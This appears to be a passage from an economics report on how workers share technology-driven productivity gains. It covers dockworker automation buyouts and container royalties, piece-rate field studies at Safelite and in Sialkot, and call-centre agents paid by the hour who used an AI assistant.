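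The buyout's main weakness was that the two sides set the price before they knew how large the gain would be, so the payment did not grow when containers made the gain much larger. In the next big round of bargaining, the union asked for a guaranteed full week's pay, more control over container work and an end to the mechanization fund. After a long strike, the first since 1948, the employers agreed in February 1972 to guarantee fully registered workers 36 hours' pay a week and probationary workers half as much.

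Since then, West Coast dockworkers have agreed to new technology several times in return for concessions. According to the Pacific Maritime Association's *Contract Highlights*, employers won the right to introduce modern technology in 2002 and automation in 2008. In exchange, workers got higher pay and pensions, minimum staffing at automated terminals, and the work of maintaining the automated equipment. The guarantee now covers up to 40 hours a week.

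The Pacific Maritime Association's *Pay and Benefits Fact Sheet* (2025) puts the average 2024 earnings of full-time registered workers at $243,000. That figure comes from the employers, who have a reason to advertise high pay, and it covers only those paid for at least 2,000 hours. Still, dockworkers have done much better than would be expected from an hourly contract alone. Their pension plan also pays $39.1 million a month to 9,392 people, an average of about $50,000 a year each.

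### The East Coast royalty

On the East and Gulf coasts, the International Longshoremen's Association (ILA) instead received a payment per ton. Shipping lines pay this *container royalty* on containerised cargo that ILA members did not pack or unpack, to compensate the members for work that moved from the pier to inland warehouses. The first royalty dates from 1960, and the unions and employers added others later.

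The CRCC Fund, which collects the money, explains the calculation in its *Frequently Asked Questions*. After each voyage, the shipping line reports the weight of every container, the fund converts it to long tons of 2,240 pounds, and the line receives a single bill. There is no charge for empty containers. The table shows the charges under the United States Maritime Alliance's *Master Contract* (2026), the current agreement between the ILA and the East Coast employers' group, and the amounts due on a container holding 20 tons.

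| Charge | Per ton | 20-ton container | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| First and Third royalties | $2.00 | $40 | Cash payments to dockworkers |
| Second and Fourth royalties | $2.50 | $50 | Health care |
| Fifth royalty | $0.85 | $17 | Local health, holiday and vacation funds |
| Freight station charge | $0.25 | $5 | Training and subsidised container packing |
| Total | $5.60 | $112 | |

Only the first $2 reaches dockworkers as cash, usually once a year. Since October 2021, a worker in the West Gulf ports has needed 1,200 hours in the year and an average of 1,000 hours a year to qualify, according to the ILA District's *The number of hours needed to qualify for Container Royalty has changed!*. Someone who works 1,100 hours gets no payment, although their work helped bring in the money. Retiring members can qualify with 500 hours in their final year if they meet the average.

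The United States Maritime Alliance's *2024 Annual Report* records 179.8 million tons of cargo and 49.1 million hours of work in the 2024 contract year. At $2 a ton, the royalty pool would have been at most $360 million, or about $7.30 for each hour worked, when the top basic wage was $39. Split equally among the 24,000 container workers that FreightWaves reports in *ILA members overwhelmingly approve new contract covering East, Gulf coast ports*, this would be about $15,000 each. The actual pool was smaller because some cargo carries a reduced royalty or none. But workers who miss the hours threshold leave more for the others, so some payments could still exceed $15,000.

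A royalty protects workers better than a buyout if the gain turns out to be larger than expected. The worker in the earlier example earns $30 an hour, and their output rises from 10 units an hour to 12, each worth $5. If the union wins a royalty of 50 cents on every unit made with the new machine, the worker gets another $6 an hour, the same as under the $3 piece rate. If a better machine later raises output to 24 units, the royalty pays $12 an hour, while a buyout of $6 an hour would still pay $6. But the worker's share of the gain falls even with the royalty. An hour's output is now worth $120, which is $70 more than at the start, and $12 is 17% of that gain, compared with 60% of the original $10 gain.

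Inflation also erodes the value of a levy fixed in dollars. The First and Third royalties are each still $1 a ton, although consumer prices have risen roughly tenfold since 1960 and fivefold since 1977, when the Third royalty began.

Employers have also taken back part of the royalty money. The United States Maritime Alliance's *Master Contract* for 2012 to 2018 guaranteed dockworkers at least the total paid out in 2011, and the two sides split anything above that equally. Under the International Longshoremen's Association's *USMX-ILA Master Contract Memorandum of Settlement* (2018), the union took the first $15 million of the excess and half of the rest, with the initial amount rising to $19 million by 2023. If the excess in the final year had been $39 million, the union would have controlled $29 million and the employers $10 million.

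### The 2024 strike and the new contract

ILA members went on strike on 1 October 2024, closing ports from Maine to Texas. They returned on 3 October after the employers agreed to a large raise, but the two sides took until January to settle the rules on automation. *US East and Gulf Coast Dockworkers Ratify New Six-Year Contract* (Parmar, 2025) reports that the strike pushed up shipping prices and caused backlogs at some three dozen ports. Nearly 99% of the members who voted approved the deal in February 2025.

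The top basic wage rose immediately from $39 to $45 an hour, reached $54 in October 2026 and will reach $63 in October 2029, a total increase of 62%. The starting wage rose from $20 to $27 and then to $30. New workers can now reach the top rate in four years instead of six, though they need 800 hours of work for a year to count, up from 700. All First and Third royalties collected in a port, after expenses, now go to eligible workers there, so employers no longer take part of the excess.

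Much of the 62% raise looks like catching up with prices and sharing the rents that shipping lines earned during the pandemic, rather than sharing a productivity gain. The previous contract had raised the top wage by only 11%, from $35 to $39, and the United States Maritime Alliance acknowledges that pay had not kept up with inflation while some shipping lines prospered. Its figures also imply that dockworkers handled 3.7 tons per hour of work in both 2014 and 2024. This measure is crude because the hours include some work on other cargo, but it shows no sign of a recent jump in productivity that could pay for the raise.

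The contract bans fully automated terminals and equipment, which it defines as "devoid of human interaction". It also bans remotely operated cranes for loading and unloading ships. Terminals can use remotely operated cranes to stack containers in the yard, with at least one operator per machine when they are serving ships and trucks at the same time.

Other new technology requires an agreement on staffing. If the employer and the local union cannot reach one within 120 days, a joint committee has 30 days to resolve the dispute before it goes to binding arbitration. A terminal that breaks the rules pays $10,000 a day into the local royalty fund. The International Longshoremen's Association described the result as "full protections against automation", while the employers emphasised that fixed deadlines would let them proceed with new equipment. Both descriptions have some basis, because the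 union can delay a machine and bargain over who runs it, but an arbitrator can eventually approve the machine over the union's objection.

### Who paid and who missed out

Shipping lines pay the royalties, and they or the terminal operators pay the wages. These companies can probably pass on much of the cost because every line that uses these ports faces the same contract, much as every mill in a Lancashire district paid the same list price. S&P Global reports a Journal of Commerce estimate that the new wages will add $4.95 billion to labour costs through 2030, assuming hours keep growing by 4.3% a year. At 2024 tonnage, that is about $4.60 a ton, or a fifth of a cent per pound of cargo, which importers and consumers would barely notice on most goods.

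The losses to other workers are harder to see. The 1960 agreement limited its benefits to "present fully registered" longshoremen and clerks. Casual workers, who filled in when there was extra work, got nothing from the fund even though they were likely to lose shifts first. People who might have become dockworkers if the workforce had not shrunk by 5,000 also got nothing. On the East Coast today, someone who starts at $30 works alongside people who earn $54, and may not work enough hours to receive a royalty payment. The warehouse staff who pack containers inland receive none of the royalty, although the shipping line has to pay it because of their work.

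Royalties also fall at ports that lose traffic. The 2012 contract guaranteed a minimum royalty payout across all ports, but the current one does not, and it ties payments to the cargo each port handles. A port that loses a third of its tonnage loses about a third of its royalties, and its workers lose hours as well. The Fifth royalty provides minimum payments to each port and extra help for local benefit funds that run short, but the contract does not allow that money to replace the lost cash payments.

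### Could other workers do the same?

Sceptics can reasonably object that dockworkers won these terms because they control a bottleneck, since a closed port holds up goods worth far more than the wages in dispute. Even a small group can have this power. In November 2026, about 250 watchmen at Los Angeles and Long Beach, some 2% of the workers there, were negotiating a new contract. Employers said a strike would disrupt terminals handling more than half of the two ports' cargo, according to MarineLink's *Los Angeles, Long Beach Port Workers Extend Labor Negotiations* (2026). gCaptain's *Southern California Port Employers, Watchmen Union Reach Tentative Deal* (2026) reports that the two sides reached a tentative deal on 21 November.

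The royalty is some of the best evidence for this objection. In 2014, the ILA and the employers cut the total charge on Caribbean cargo at several southern ports from $5.10 a ton to 55 cents, according to the Federal Maritime Commission's *USMX-ILA Master Contract Memorandum of Settlement* filings. The current contract allows new discounts like this only when they are essential to preserving the ILA workforce in a port. The union seems to have given up almost 90% of the charge to keep work where cargo could go elsewhere.

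One reply is that dockworkers had to create much of their bottleneck by organizing across ports, because workers at a single port have little power if ships can use the next one. In 1934, after a bitter strike, an arbitration award gave West Coast dockworkers common standards for the whole coast, and in 1938 the National Labor Relations Board ruled that the coast was a single bargaining unit. The ILA still defends its claim to port work. It sought $500 million in damages after its members did not get all the work at a new terminal in Charleston, and in 2024 the parties agreed to arbitrate. Workers in other industries could also bargain together across employers, although a call-centre union negotiating over AI has less power if the company can send the calls to another country.

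The dockworkers' control of a bottleneck explains the size of their gains better than it explains how they obtained them. Lancashire's spinners, who could not hold up a country's trade, still negotiated half of the gain from faster machines. A levy per unit needs only a unit that both sides can count and a way to check the employer's figures. For a buyout, workers must have a right or a rule that the employer wants to buy. In 1960, West Coast dockworkers had load limits and gang-size rules to sell. Hourly workers whose employer can already introduce a new tool without their consent would first have to win the right to refuse it.

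## Windscreen fitters and football makers: two field studies of piece rates

In the mills and on the docks, machines, pay rules and prices often changed together, so it is hard to tell what effect each had. Two more recent studies come closer to separating these effects. In the 1990s, an American windscreen company switched its installers from hourly pay to piece rates without changing their tools. In 2012, researchers gave football makers in Pakistan a better tool without changing their piece rates.

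### Safelite's switch to piece rates

Safelite, then the largest installer of car glass in the United States, paid its installers by the hour until January 1994. Over the next 18 months it moved them in stages to a piece rate, which averaged about $20 for each piece of glass they fitted. Edward Lazear's *Performance Pay and Productivity* (1996) draws on monthly records for 3,707 installers over 19 months. Most of them had worked under both systems, so Lazear could compare the same person's output before and after the switch.

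Safelite also guaranteed about $11 an hour, close to the old wage, to anyone whose piece earnings fell short. At a flat $20 per windscreen, an installer had to fit more than 4.4 in an eight-hour day to beat the guarantee, and only about one in ten worked that fast. Actual rates varied, and the payroll totals imply an average above $20, but many installers were still paid the guarantee, so fitting one more windscreen often added nothing to their weekly pay.

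Output still rose by 20%, from 2.69 windscreens a day for the average installer on hourly pay to 3.23 on piece rates. But demand for car glass depends on storms and on how much people drive, and when Lazear adjusted for the month and year, the increase was 43%. The published version of *Performance Pay and Productivity* (2000) puts it at 44%. The adjustment more than doubles the raw figure, which is a reason not to rely on the exact number.

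Individual installers' output rose by about 22% after the switch, so a little over half of the total increase came from the same people working faster or harder. Most of the rest probably came from changes in who worked there. Departures increased after the switch, but not among the most productive installers, and new recruits seem to have been better than earlier ones once Lazear allowed for their inexperience. Some of the remaining increase may also reflect the order in which Safelite switched its workers.

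The increase in installers' output grew from about a third at the switch to piece rates to about 70% after a year, which suggests it was not only due to the scheme being new. But slower installers were leaving throughout, and that alone would raise the average.

### How Safelite and its installers divided the gain

A given installer's pay rose by about 10%, compared with the 22% rise in output. Lazear concludes that the installers captured about half of the gain from their own extra productivity.

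Suppose an installer earned $100 a day before the switch and $110 after it. At the old labour cost per windscreen, the installer's higher output would have cost Safelite $122. Of the $22 difference, the installer received $10, or 45%, and the company saved $12. This calculation holds if Safelite would otherwise have hired more people to fit the same windscreens, which is plausible because faster fitting doesn't increase the number of broken windscreens.

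If the extra windscreens were extra sales won from rival firms, the gain is the full value of the additional work, and the installer's share of it is smaller. If pay had been 60% of the value of output, as in the $30-an-hour example, value would have risen from $50 to $61 an hour and pay from $30 to $33, a pass-through of 27%.

Safelite did better across its whole workforce than it did with any one installer. Output per worker rose by 43% while average pay rose by only about 7%, and the average labour cost of fitting a windscreen fell from $44.48 to $35.23. These averages somewhat overstate the benefit of the piece rate, because Safelite switched its lower-wage areas first. Still, the company replaced some slow installers on high hourly wages with faster ones, and it did not have to share that part of the gain with those who left.

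Safelite changed how it paid installers but not the tools they used. The 22% therefore measures the extra output they could have produced under hourly pay but didn't, and part of the 10% raise paid them for working harder. If an AI tool let installers fit more windscreens with no extra effort, the $20 rate would pass on part of that gain too, but only for as long as Safelite kept the rate unchanged. Lazear's records stop in July 1995, soon after the last installers had switched to piece rates, so they cannot show how long Safelite kept it unchanged.

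### A shoemaker that gave up piece rates

While Safelite was adopting piece rates, most American shoe manufacturers were abandoning them. The share of the industry's workers who earned piece rates fell from about 90% in the 1940s to less than 25% by the late 1990s. *The Last American Shoe Manufacturers* (Freeman and Kleiner, 1998) reports that when one firm dropped piece rates, its productivity fell but it ended up with more money to divide.

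The firm made work shoes and boots at two unionised plants in a small Midwestern city. It moved its workers to hourly pay over about two and a half years, starting in 1990. Helper, Kleiner and Wang (2010), in *Analyzing Compensation Methods in Manufacturing*, estimate that a workforce of a given size produced nearly a fifth fewer shoes. Managers had not expected this and had to schedule up to ten hours of overtime a week. Yet gross profit per worker, meaning sales minus materials and labour, rose by nearly a fifth.

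One reason was that the piece rate had rewarded speed regardless of how much leather workers wasted, and the firm paid for the waste. Materials cost the firm about two and a half times as much as production labour, and after the switch the material cost per pair fell by about a sixth. The firm also needed fewer inspectors to catch hurried work, held less unfinished stock, and spent much less on compensation for injured workers.

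The old system had also made it harder to introduce new styles. Each one needed a new rate, and experienced workers avoided unfamiliar shoes because they would earn less while they learned. On hourly pay, the firm introduced about 13 new styles a year, up from six. A car parts maker that Helper and colleagues also studied had the same trouble with new products. It replaced piece rates with an hourly wage and a group bonus, and its output also fell while its profit rose.

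The shoemaker based each existing worker's hourly wage on their piece earnings over the previous 26 weeks, so existing workers kept roughly their old pay while working at a less frantic pace. New workers started on lower wages. The firm kept much of the saving, and labour's share of its costs fell.

Besides switching to hourly pay, the firm reorganised its production lines, trained workers to do several jobs and cut its inventory. Monthly Labor Review's *Productivity down, costs down?* (2005) quotes Freeman and Kleiner's warning against trying to isolate one policy from such a package. Hourly pay alone might have reduced output without saving much. But the other changes would have been hard to introduce under piece rates, because the firm wanted workers to switch tasks and help one another, and time spent doing so would have reduced their pay.

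Safelite's work was easier to price than shoemaking. One person fits a windscreen, and a bad fitting usually shows up quickly as broken glass. The installer then had to redo the job without pay and buy the replacement glass before taking on more paid work. Many workers help make a shoe, so a wasteful cut or a poor seam is harder to trace to one of them.

### A die that saved material

Sialkot, a city in Pakistan, makes about 30 million footballs a year. The usual design has 20 hexagonal panels and 12 pentagonal ones. Workers cut the panels from sheets of artificial leather with a metal die and a hydraulic press. Hexagons fit together with few gaps, but pentagons leave more, and even experienced cutters wasted 20–24% of each sheet when cutting them.

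*Organizational Barriers to Technology Adoption* (Atkin, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2017) describes how the research team developed a better die for cutting pentagons. The team had paid a consultant $4,125 to find an improvement, without success, before one member noticed a different cutting pattern in an online video of a Chinese factory. The team's die offset the pentagons so that they packed more tightly, which raised the yield from about 250 per sheet to at least 272.

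The saving was around 1% of the cost of a ball, in an industry with profit margins of about 8%. The median firm would save $413 a month even if it paid its cutters for twice as much time on the pentagons. It could recover the costs of switching, including about $100 for a die, in 43 days.

In May 2012, Atkin and colleagues gave the die and a demonstration to 35 randomly chosen firms. Another 18 firms received its value in cash, and 79 received nothing. Fifteen months later, only five of the 35 had made more than 1,000 balls with it. When the researchers asked the others why, 10 of the 18 that answered said the main reason was that their cutters were unwilling to use it.

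More than 90% of the firms paid cutters by the ball. One of the largest firms in the city paid a monthly salary and a bonus instead. It had not been given a die, but it bought 32 in the same 15 months.

### An hour at the cutting press

A typical cutter earned 1.5 rupees a ball (100 rupees were worth about $1). With the old die, a cutter took about 2 minutes 15 seconds to cut a sheet of 250 pentagons, or 6.5 seconds for the 12 in a ball. Atkin and colleagues assume that pentagons take a third of the cutting time, so the hexagons take another 13 seconds. At that pace, a cutter produces enough pieces for 185 balls an hour and earns 278 rupees.

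After some practice with the new die, cutters averaged 2 minutes 52 seconds a sheet. Each sheet now yielded 272 pentagons, so cutting the pentagons for one ball took 7.6 seconds. At that pace, a cutter finishes 175 balls an hour and earns 263 rupees, about 5% less than with the old die. A beginner might be much slower. If the pentagons took twice as long as with the old die, hourly earnings would fall by a quarter.

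| | Old die | New die, after practice | New die, pentagons take twice as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting time per ball | 19.4 seconds | 20.5 seconds | 25.9 seconds |
| Balls cut in an hour | 185 | 175 | 139 |
| Cutter's earnings | Rs 278 | Rs 263 | Rs 208 |
| Firm's saving on material | None | About Rs 350 | About Rs 280 |

These are earnings for an hour of continuous cutting, but cutters did not cut all day. The last row uses a saving of about 2 rupees a ball, based on a cheap promotional ball that cost 211 rupees to make.

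The practised cutter loses 15 rupees an hour, and the firm saves more than the cutter's entire earnings. Raising the piece rate from 1.5 rupees a ball to 1.59 would make up the loss. Most firms in Sialkot set piece rates in round numbers, but even raising the rate to 2 rupees would have cost the firm only a quarter of its saving and given the cutter a large raise.

Only one firm reported changing wages because of the die, and 10 of the 24 firms with full records left the head cutter's pay unchanged for 13 months while prices rose by 8.4%. Asked why they had not paid workers for using the die, owners most often said that workers would then expect extra money for other things. Cutters mostly said it was not their place to suggest a new pay scheme. Atkin and colleagues add that owners may have had a good reason to keep rates fixed, since never changing them avoids the ratchet effect. Fixed rates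 also mean that workers get no raise when a useful tool slows them down.

### A month's pay for a demonstration

In September 2013, the researchers tested whether the cutters' pay was really the obstacle. They divided the 31 firms that had received the die and were still in business into two groups at random. Owners in both groups got a reminder about the die and an offer of another demonstration. In one group, the researchers also offered $150 to a cutter and $120 to a printer, about a month's earnings for each, if they could show the owner that they were competent with it. (Printers had to adjust to the new arrangement of the panels, and some feared that it would slow them down too.)

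Each group contained 13 firms that had not yet adopted the die. Within six months, five of the 13 firms offered the payment were using the die, and none of the other 13 were. One of those other 13 adopted it later. The two payments together totalled less than the median firm would save in a month.

The visits also showed how cutters had withheld information from owners. One cutter privately told the researchers that the new die gave 10 to 12 extra pieces a sheet, then told the owner it was "only 2 to 4 extra panels". The owner asked for a demonstration and watched him cut 275 pentagons in under two and a half minutes, and the firm adopted the die. At another firm, a cutter turned down the $150 because he expected no share of the saving and thought the money was "not worth all the tensions in future".

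Atkin and colleagues use a model to explain why owners listened to cutters, even though they presumably knew that cutters had interests of their own. In the model, the cutter understands a new tool better than the owner does. Both would reject a die that is slower and saves nothing, and welcome one that is faster. They disagree only about a die that is slower but saves material. If such dies are rare, the owner is better off on the whole following the cutter's advice, even though this means occasionally missing a good tool.

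The payments made the die cheaper to adopt, but that alone probably doesn't explain the rise in adoption. Atkin and colleagues estimate that a subsidy of the same size would have raised adoption by at most 10 percentage points, unless owners were almost certain that the die didn't work. The actual rise was 32 points. Owners may also have taken the money as a sign of the researchers' confidence, which is harder to rule out, though the researchers had already been recommending the die for more than a year. With only 31 firms, the size of the effect is uncertain, but a result this strong would rarely arise by chance.

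Sialkot's cutters had accepted an earlier new tool. In 1994, firms began replacing a die that cut one pentagon at a time with one that cut two, which was much faster but saved no material. All 14 owners who could remember the change said they had adopted the new die within six months of hearing about it, and 23 of 24 recalled no resistance from cutters. Very few changed how they paid. A piece rate rewards workers only for the kind of gain it measures. Paying by the ball rewarded cutters for speed but not for saving leather, so the same kind of contract helped the two-pentagon die spread and held back a tool that saved leather.

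### Beyond windscreens and footballs

The Sialkot result should carry over to other work where employees earn by the unit and know more about a tool than the person who decides whether to use it. Suppose an insurer pays claims handlers for each claim they process and introduces AI software that catches costly errors but adds a minute of checking to each claim. The insurer gains, but the handlers earn less per hour, so they have a reason to report that the software is useless. If the software instead saves a minute by drafting the decision letter, the handlers will want it, at least until the insurer cuts the rate. Salaried employees have other reasons to resist AI tools or hide their use of them.

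The remedy may carry over less well to AI. A practised cutter earning about $150 a month who lost 5% of that income would take a year and a half to lose as much as the bonus paid. Cutters' labour also made up less than 1% of the cost of a ball, so the firms could easily have afforded to cover the cutters' losses. The die slightly increased cutting time, so it did not threaten anyone's job. A month's pay would be poor compensation for helping an employer adopt software that might make the worker unnecessary.

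Safelite's result depends on work that is easy to count and faults that are easy to trace, and Lazear doubts that piece rates would work as well for managers and professionals. A firm that pays for each report or line of code could easily get more of them and be worse off. AI makes this worse where it lets a worker produce many mediocre units with little effort, since the employer then has to pay someone to check them, as the shoemaker paid its inspectors.

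Managers at Safelite and at the shoemaker also chose to change their pay rules, presumably because they expected to benefit. The higher profits at both firms are therefore weak evidence of what would happen if an average employer did the same. Atkin and colleagues chose at random which firms received the die and which were offered the payments, so their experiment avoids this problem, although a third of the firms offered the payments refused to take part.

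## Call-centre agents paid by the hour

A customer-support agent's output is about as easy to count as a windscreen fitter's, because software logs every conversation. But the agents in one of the first large studies of generative AI in a real workplace earned most of their pay by the hour. That study, *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023; published in the Quarterly Journal of Economics in 2025), followed 5,172 agents while the large American software firm they served introduced an AI assistant.

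The agents used text chat to answer technical questions from small American businesses. About nine in ten worked outside the United States, mostly in the Philippines, and some worked for subcontractors. A typical chat lasted 40 minutes, and agents spent most of that time working out what was wrong. The assistant, which ran on a version of OpenAI's GPT-3, suggested replies during the chat and linked to relevant technical documents. Only the agents saw the suggestions, which they could use, edit or ignore.

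Most of the rollout took place between autumn 2020 and early 2021. Only two people ran the training, and the budget covered a limited number of agents, so members of the same team started at different times. Brynjolfsson and colleagues could therefore compare how output changed for agents who got the assistant with how it changed for those who did not yet have it. Managers chose who went first and might have favoured their stronger staff, but a check based on when each team first got access gave almost the same results for speed.

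### Faster chats, mostly from newer agents

With the assistant, agents resolved about 0.3 more issues an hour, a 15% rise from just under 2. Their chats were 3.7 minutes shorter, and they handled more chats at once. On average, customers were as satisfied as before, and agents resolved a slightly higher share of problems, though that increase could be due to chance. The productivity gain appeared in the first month and lasted until the data ended.

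With the assistant, less experienced and less skilled agents resolved about 30% more issues per hour. Assisted agents with two months' experience did as well as unassisted agents with more than six months' experience. The most skilled fifth had no significant gain in issues resolved per hour. They handled slightly more chats, but their resolution rates and customer ratings fell a little, perhaps because they accepted adequate suggestions when they could have written better replies.

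GPT-3 is far weaker than current models, so the 15% is a poor guide to what today's tools can do. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment at the Chinese company Alibaba, also found faster service. Agents with an assistant replied sooner and wrote a larger share of the messages, even later in the chat, when the assistant no longer operated.

### The hourly wage and the bonus

An agent who earns $20 an hour and resolves 2 issues an hour costs the employer $10 per issue. If the agent resolves 2.3 an hour with an AI tool, the cost falls to about $8.70 per issue, and the wage is still $20. Those 2.3 issues would previously have cost $23, so the employer saves $3 an hour, minus the price of the tool.

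Faster support doesn't by itself give more customers a problem to report, so the employer may take the saving by buying fewer hours. Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate that the firm could have handled the same number of issues with 12% fewer hours. But better service might encourage more people to ask for help, which would offset some of the cut.

The agents generally earned a base hourly wage plus bonuses for hitting targets, such as a number of chats per hour or a resolution rate. Managers estimated that bonuses made up 20–40% of a typical agent's take-home pay.

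Suppose the $20 consists of a $14 wage and a $6 bonus. If the bonus rose in line with output, an agent who went from 2 issues to 2.3 would earn $20.90 and get 90 cents of the $3 saving. If the bonus instead depended on reaching a fixed target of 2 issues an hour, an agent who already met the target would get nothing extra for reaching 2.3, but a new agent who improved from 1.6 to 2.1 would see their pay rise from $14 to $20.

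That raise may not last. The managers thought the assistant might have increased bonus pay, but also said that firms commonly adjust targets when too many agents meet them. If the target in the example rises to 2.3, the new agent drops back to $14 while still resolving about 30% more issues than before. The employer has then cut pay per resolved issue without changing the hourly wage, which is why Brynjolfsson and colleagues warn of a ratchet effect.

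The study does not show whether any of this happened. Brynjolfsson and colleagues had no data on individual pay, unlike researchers who later used Danish earnings records, and they could not observe how many people the firm hired afterwards. Their results show which agents became faster, but managers were guessing about the effect on earnings.

### Calmer chats and faster learning

Agents also gained in ways other than pay. Customers often swear at support staff or type in capital letters. After agents got the assistant, the tone of customers' messages improved by half a standard deviation, which is a large change, and requests to speak to a manager fell by almost a quarter, from about 6% of chats. Among agents with less than six months' experience, the share who left fell from 25% to about 15%. The last result is less certain because the firm may have given the tool to people it expected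 to stay.

The employer benefits from some of this too. Replacing an agent costs an American firm an estimated $10,000 to $20,000, and a more pleasant job is easier to fill without raising the wage.

Agents also seem to have learned from the assistant. When it crashed, agents who had followed its suggestions closely still finished chats faster than before they first used it, while those who had mostly ignored it showed no such improvement. Outages were rare, so the estimates are rough, but they suggest that part of the gain was skill that agents could take to another employer.

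Whether that skill raises pay depends on how many other people acquire it. New agents took eight to ten months to reach 2.5 resolved issues an hour without the assistant, but only two months if they had it from the start. If any recruit can reach that rate in two months, an employer has less reason to pay extra for someone who already works at it.

The calmer chats may not carry over to phone calls today. Futurism, citing Bloomberg, describes callers who harass human agents because they suspect them of being chatbots. Jessica Lindsey, who answers American Express calls for the outsourcing company Concentrix, says customers regularly shout at her to let them speak to a real person. That is one agent's experience, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues' data come from before ChatGPT's release, when fewer customers would have suspected this.

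### The agents who trained the tool

The assistant's developer trained it on past chats and gave extra weight to those of top performers. The best agents therefore supplied much of the know-how that made their colleagues faster, while gaining little themselves.

They could even have lost money. The first draft of the study said bonuses depended on an agent's performance relative to others, and warned that top performers' pay might fall. Suppose the $6 bonus goes to anyone who resolves at least 20% more issues than the average agent. An agent who resolves 2.5 an hour qualifies when the average is 2, because the threshold is 2.4. If the assistant raises the average to 2.3, the threshold rises to 2.76, and that agent's pay falls from $20 to $14 for the same work. The revised paper mentions specific targets and drops this warning, so it is unclear how many agents faced the risk.

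Brynjolfsson was more hopeful in HR Brew's *Preparing for generative AI’s impact on productivity may include rethinking performance management* (2023), arguing that a good manager would see top employees as more valuable because their work trains the system. A manager told the researchers that some contact centres have their most skilled agents review the AI's suggestions and write better ones. But being more valuable raises these agents' pay only if a rival employer would bid for them, and a rival could buy a finished AI assistant instead.

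Employers may have their own reason to pay for good examples. Top agents came to rely on the suggestions as quickly as everyone else, which could leave fewer original answers for the assistant's next version to learn from. In *The AI Skill Trap*, Cai (2026) models this as a problem of shared data, in which workers who rely on AI don't bear the consequences of making the data worse, so together they use AI too much. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no decline in the assistant's usefulness during their study, but the study covered only a short period.

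### Paying for the transcripts

An employer could pay agents for their contributions through a royalty similar to the dockworkers' charge on containers. Suppose 1,000 agents each use the assistant for 2,000 hours a year and resolve 2.3 issues an hour. A royalty of 10 cents per issue would raise $460,000 a year, or $4,600 each for the 100 agents whose chats contributed most. At $3 per agent-hour, the employer would save $6 million a year before the cost of the tool. RadicalxChange's *Two Radical Ways to Share AI Ownership* (2026) describes a more ambitious plan, in which people whose data trained a model would receive part of its profits and hold equity in proportion to their contribution.

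Under current US law, employers rarely have to offer agents anything for the use of their chats. *Labor as Capital* (Cullen, Li and Li, 2025) explains that American employees generally have no explicit rights over data from their work, and that copyright in what they produce on the job belongs to the employer. An employer can also argue that the hourly wage already paid for the chats. But many agents agreed to that wage when recordings were useful mainly for checking quality, and they may not have known that a recording could train a tool.

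Giving each worker the right to sell their own data could backfire, according to a model by Cullen and colleagues, although 70% of the workers they surveyed favoured this remedy. Suppose a firm could train an assistant worth $1,000 a month on the transcripts of either of two agents. If one agent refuses to sell, the firm can buy from the other, so neither can demand much. The finished tool then weakens both agents' position in the next wage negotiation. If they bargain together, a refusal costs the firm the full $1,000 a month, so they can demand a substantial share of it.

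Agents with unusual knowledge might do better on their own. The assistant saved the most time on moderately rare problems, where it had enough examples to learn from but a typical agent had little experience. Transcripts of those chats are presumably harder to replace than transcripts of password resets.

Collective ownership has problems that the model leaves out, as Cullen and colleagues acknowledge. The best agents may want payment by contribution while newer ones want equal shares, and someone has to decide whose chats improved the tool. Many contributors would also be gone before the first payment, since one industry estimate is that 60% of contact-centre agents leave each year. And if a subcontractor employs the agents, they don't bargain directly with the company that uses their data. *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (2025)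 proposes independent organisations that would negotiate for large groups of contributors, which might solve this last problem.

Without payment, workers may keep their best methods to themselves, as machinists did when they expected a rate cut. Cullen and colleagues showed 1,039 American workers one of two short videos about workplace AI. Only one explained that employers can train such systems on data from monitoring staff. People who saw it scored 35% higher on an index of unwillingness to share what they know. But when the researchers asked to train an AI on participants' survey answers, the video reduced agreement by only 3%. Support agents would also find it hard to withhold their methods, because the software records every chat and a poor answer costs them their bonus. *Expertise capture in workplace AI* (2026) describes a similar conflict between protecting one's expertise and performing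 well today.

### Staffing, monitoring and union contracts since 2025

There is more recent evidence on jobs than on pay. *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published in October 2026 by the labour-data company Revelio Labs, reports that worldwide headcount was 5.3% below its December 2023 peak and had fallen year on year for eight quarters in a row. The decline began in rich countries. In middle-income countries, call-centre jobs grew in line with other office jobs until ChatGPT appeared, then stalled or fell while other office jobs kept growing. The timing suggests that AI is a cause but doesn't prove it, and chatbots that replace agents may matter more here than assistants that speed them up.

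The same data suggest that agents have poor alternatives to their current jobs, which makes it harder for them to bargain for a share of the gain. Of those who change jobs, only 10.8% move into technical support, customer success, or software and data roles, where median pay rises by 7–13%. Half move to other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less money.

AI has also changed how employers set the bonus. Pannini and Benassi (2026), in *AI Now Scores Every Call, and Workers Cannot See the Rules*, surveyed more than 700 workers at British call centres and found that 81.3% of agents in telecoms and finance had their voices constantly recorded. The software typically also analyses the sentiment of each call. Union representatives said the resulting scores could move the variable part of pay by up to 40%, which would be $2.40 of the $6 bonus in the example above.

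Some agents saw their scores drop without explanation, and their representatives feared that the software penalised accents. Many of these agents could not find out the scoring criteria, so they did not know what to change, as they would if they had missed a target of 2.3 issues an hour. Agents disliked the tools less where a manager could correct a score. Employers often consulted representatives only after deciding to adopt the software, which left little chance to negotiate over its effect on pay.

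Recent union contracts have put more emphasis on job security than on a share of productivity gains. In November 2026, about 3,000 workers at the Canadian telecoms company TELUS, including call-centre staff, ratified a contract that raises wages by 12.25% over four years and nine months, or about 2.5% a year (St. Pierre, 2026, *3,000 United Steelworkers members reach new contract with TELUS*). It also strengthens job protections when the company redeploys work and adds commitments on possibly bringing work back to Canada. None of the terms listed in St. Pierre's summary ties pay to productivity.

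Staff at the National Abortion Hotline in the United States held a one-day strike after their employer refused even minimal limits on AI. The Communications Workers of America (CWA) reports that they won raises and protection against the employer introducing AI unilaterally. That protection gives them something to bargain with if management later wants to introduce an AI assistant, as load limits did for West Coast dockworkers. Few other agents can do the same, since nearly 90% of American workers have no union representation, according to Axios' *Inside the AI protections union workers are winning* (2026).

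## Salaried office staff: unchanged pay, and where the saved time goes

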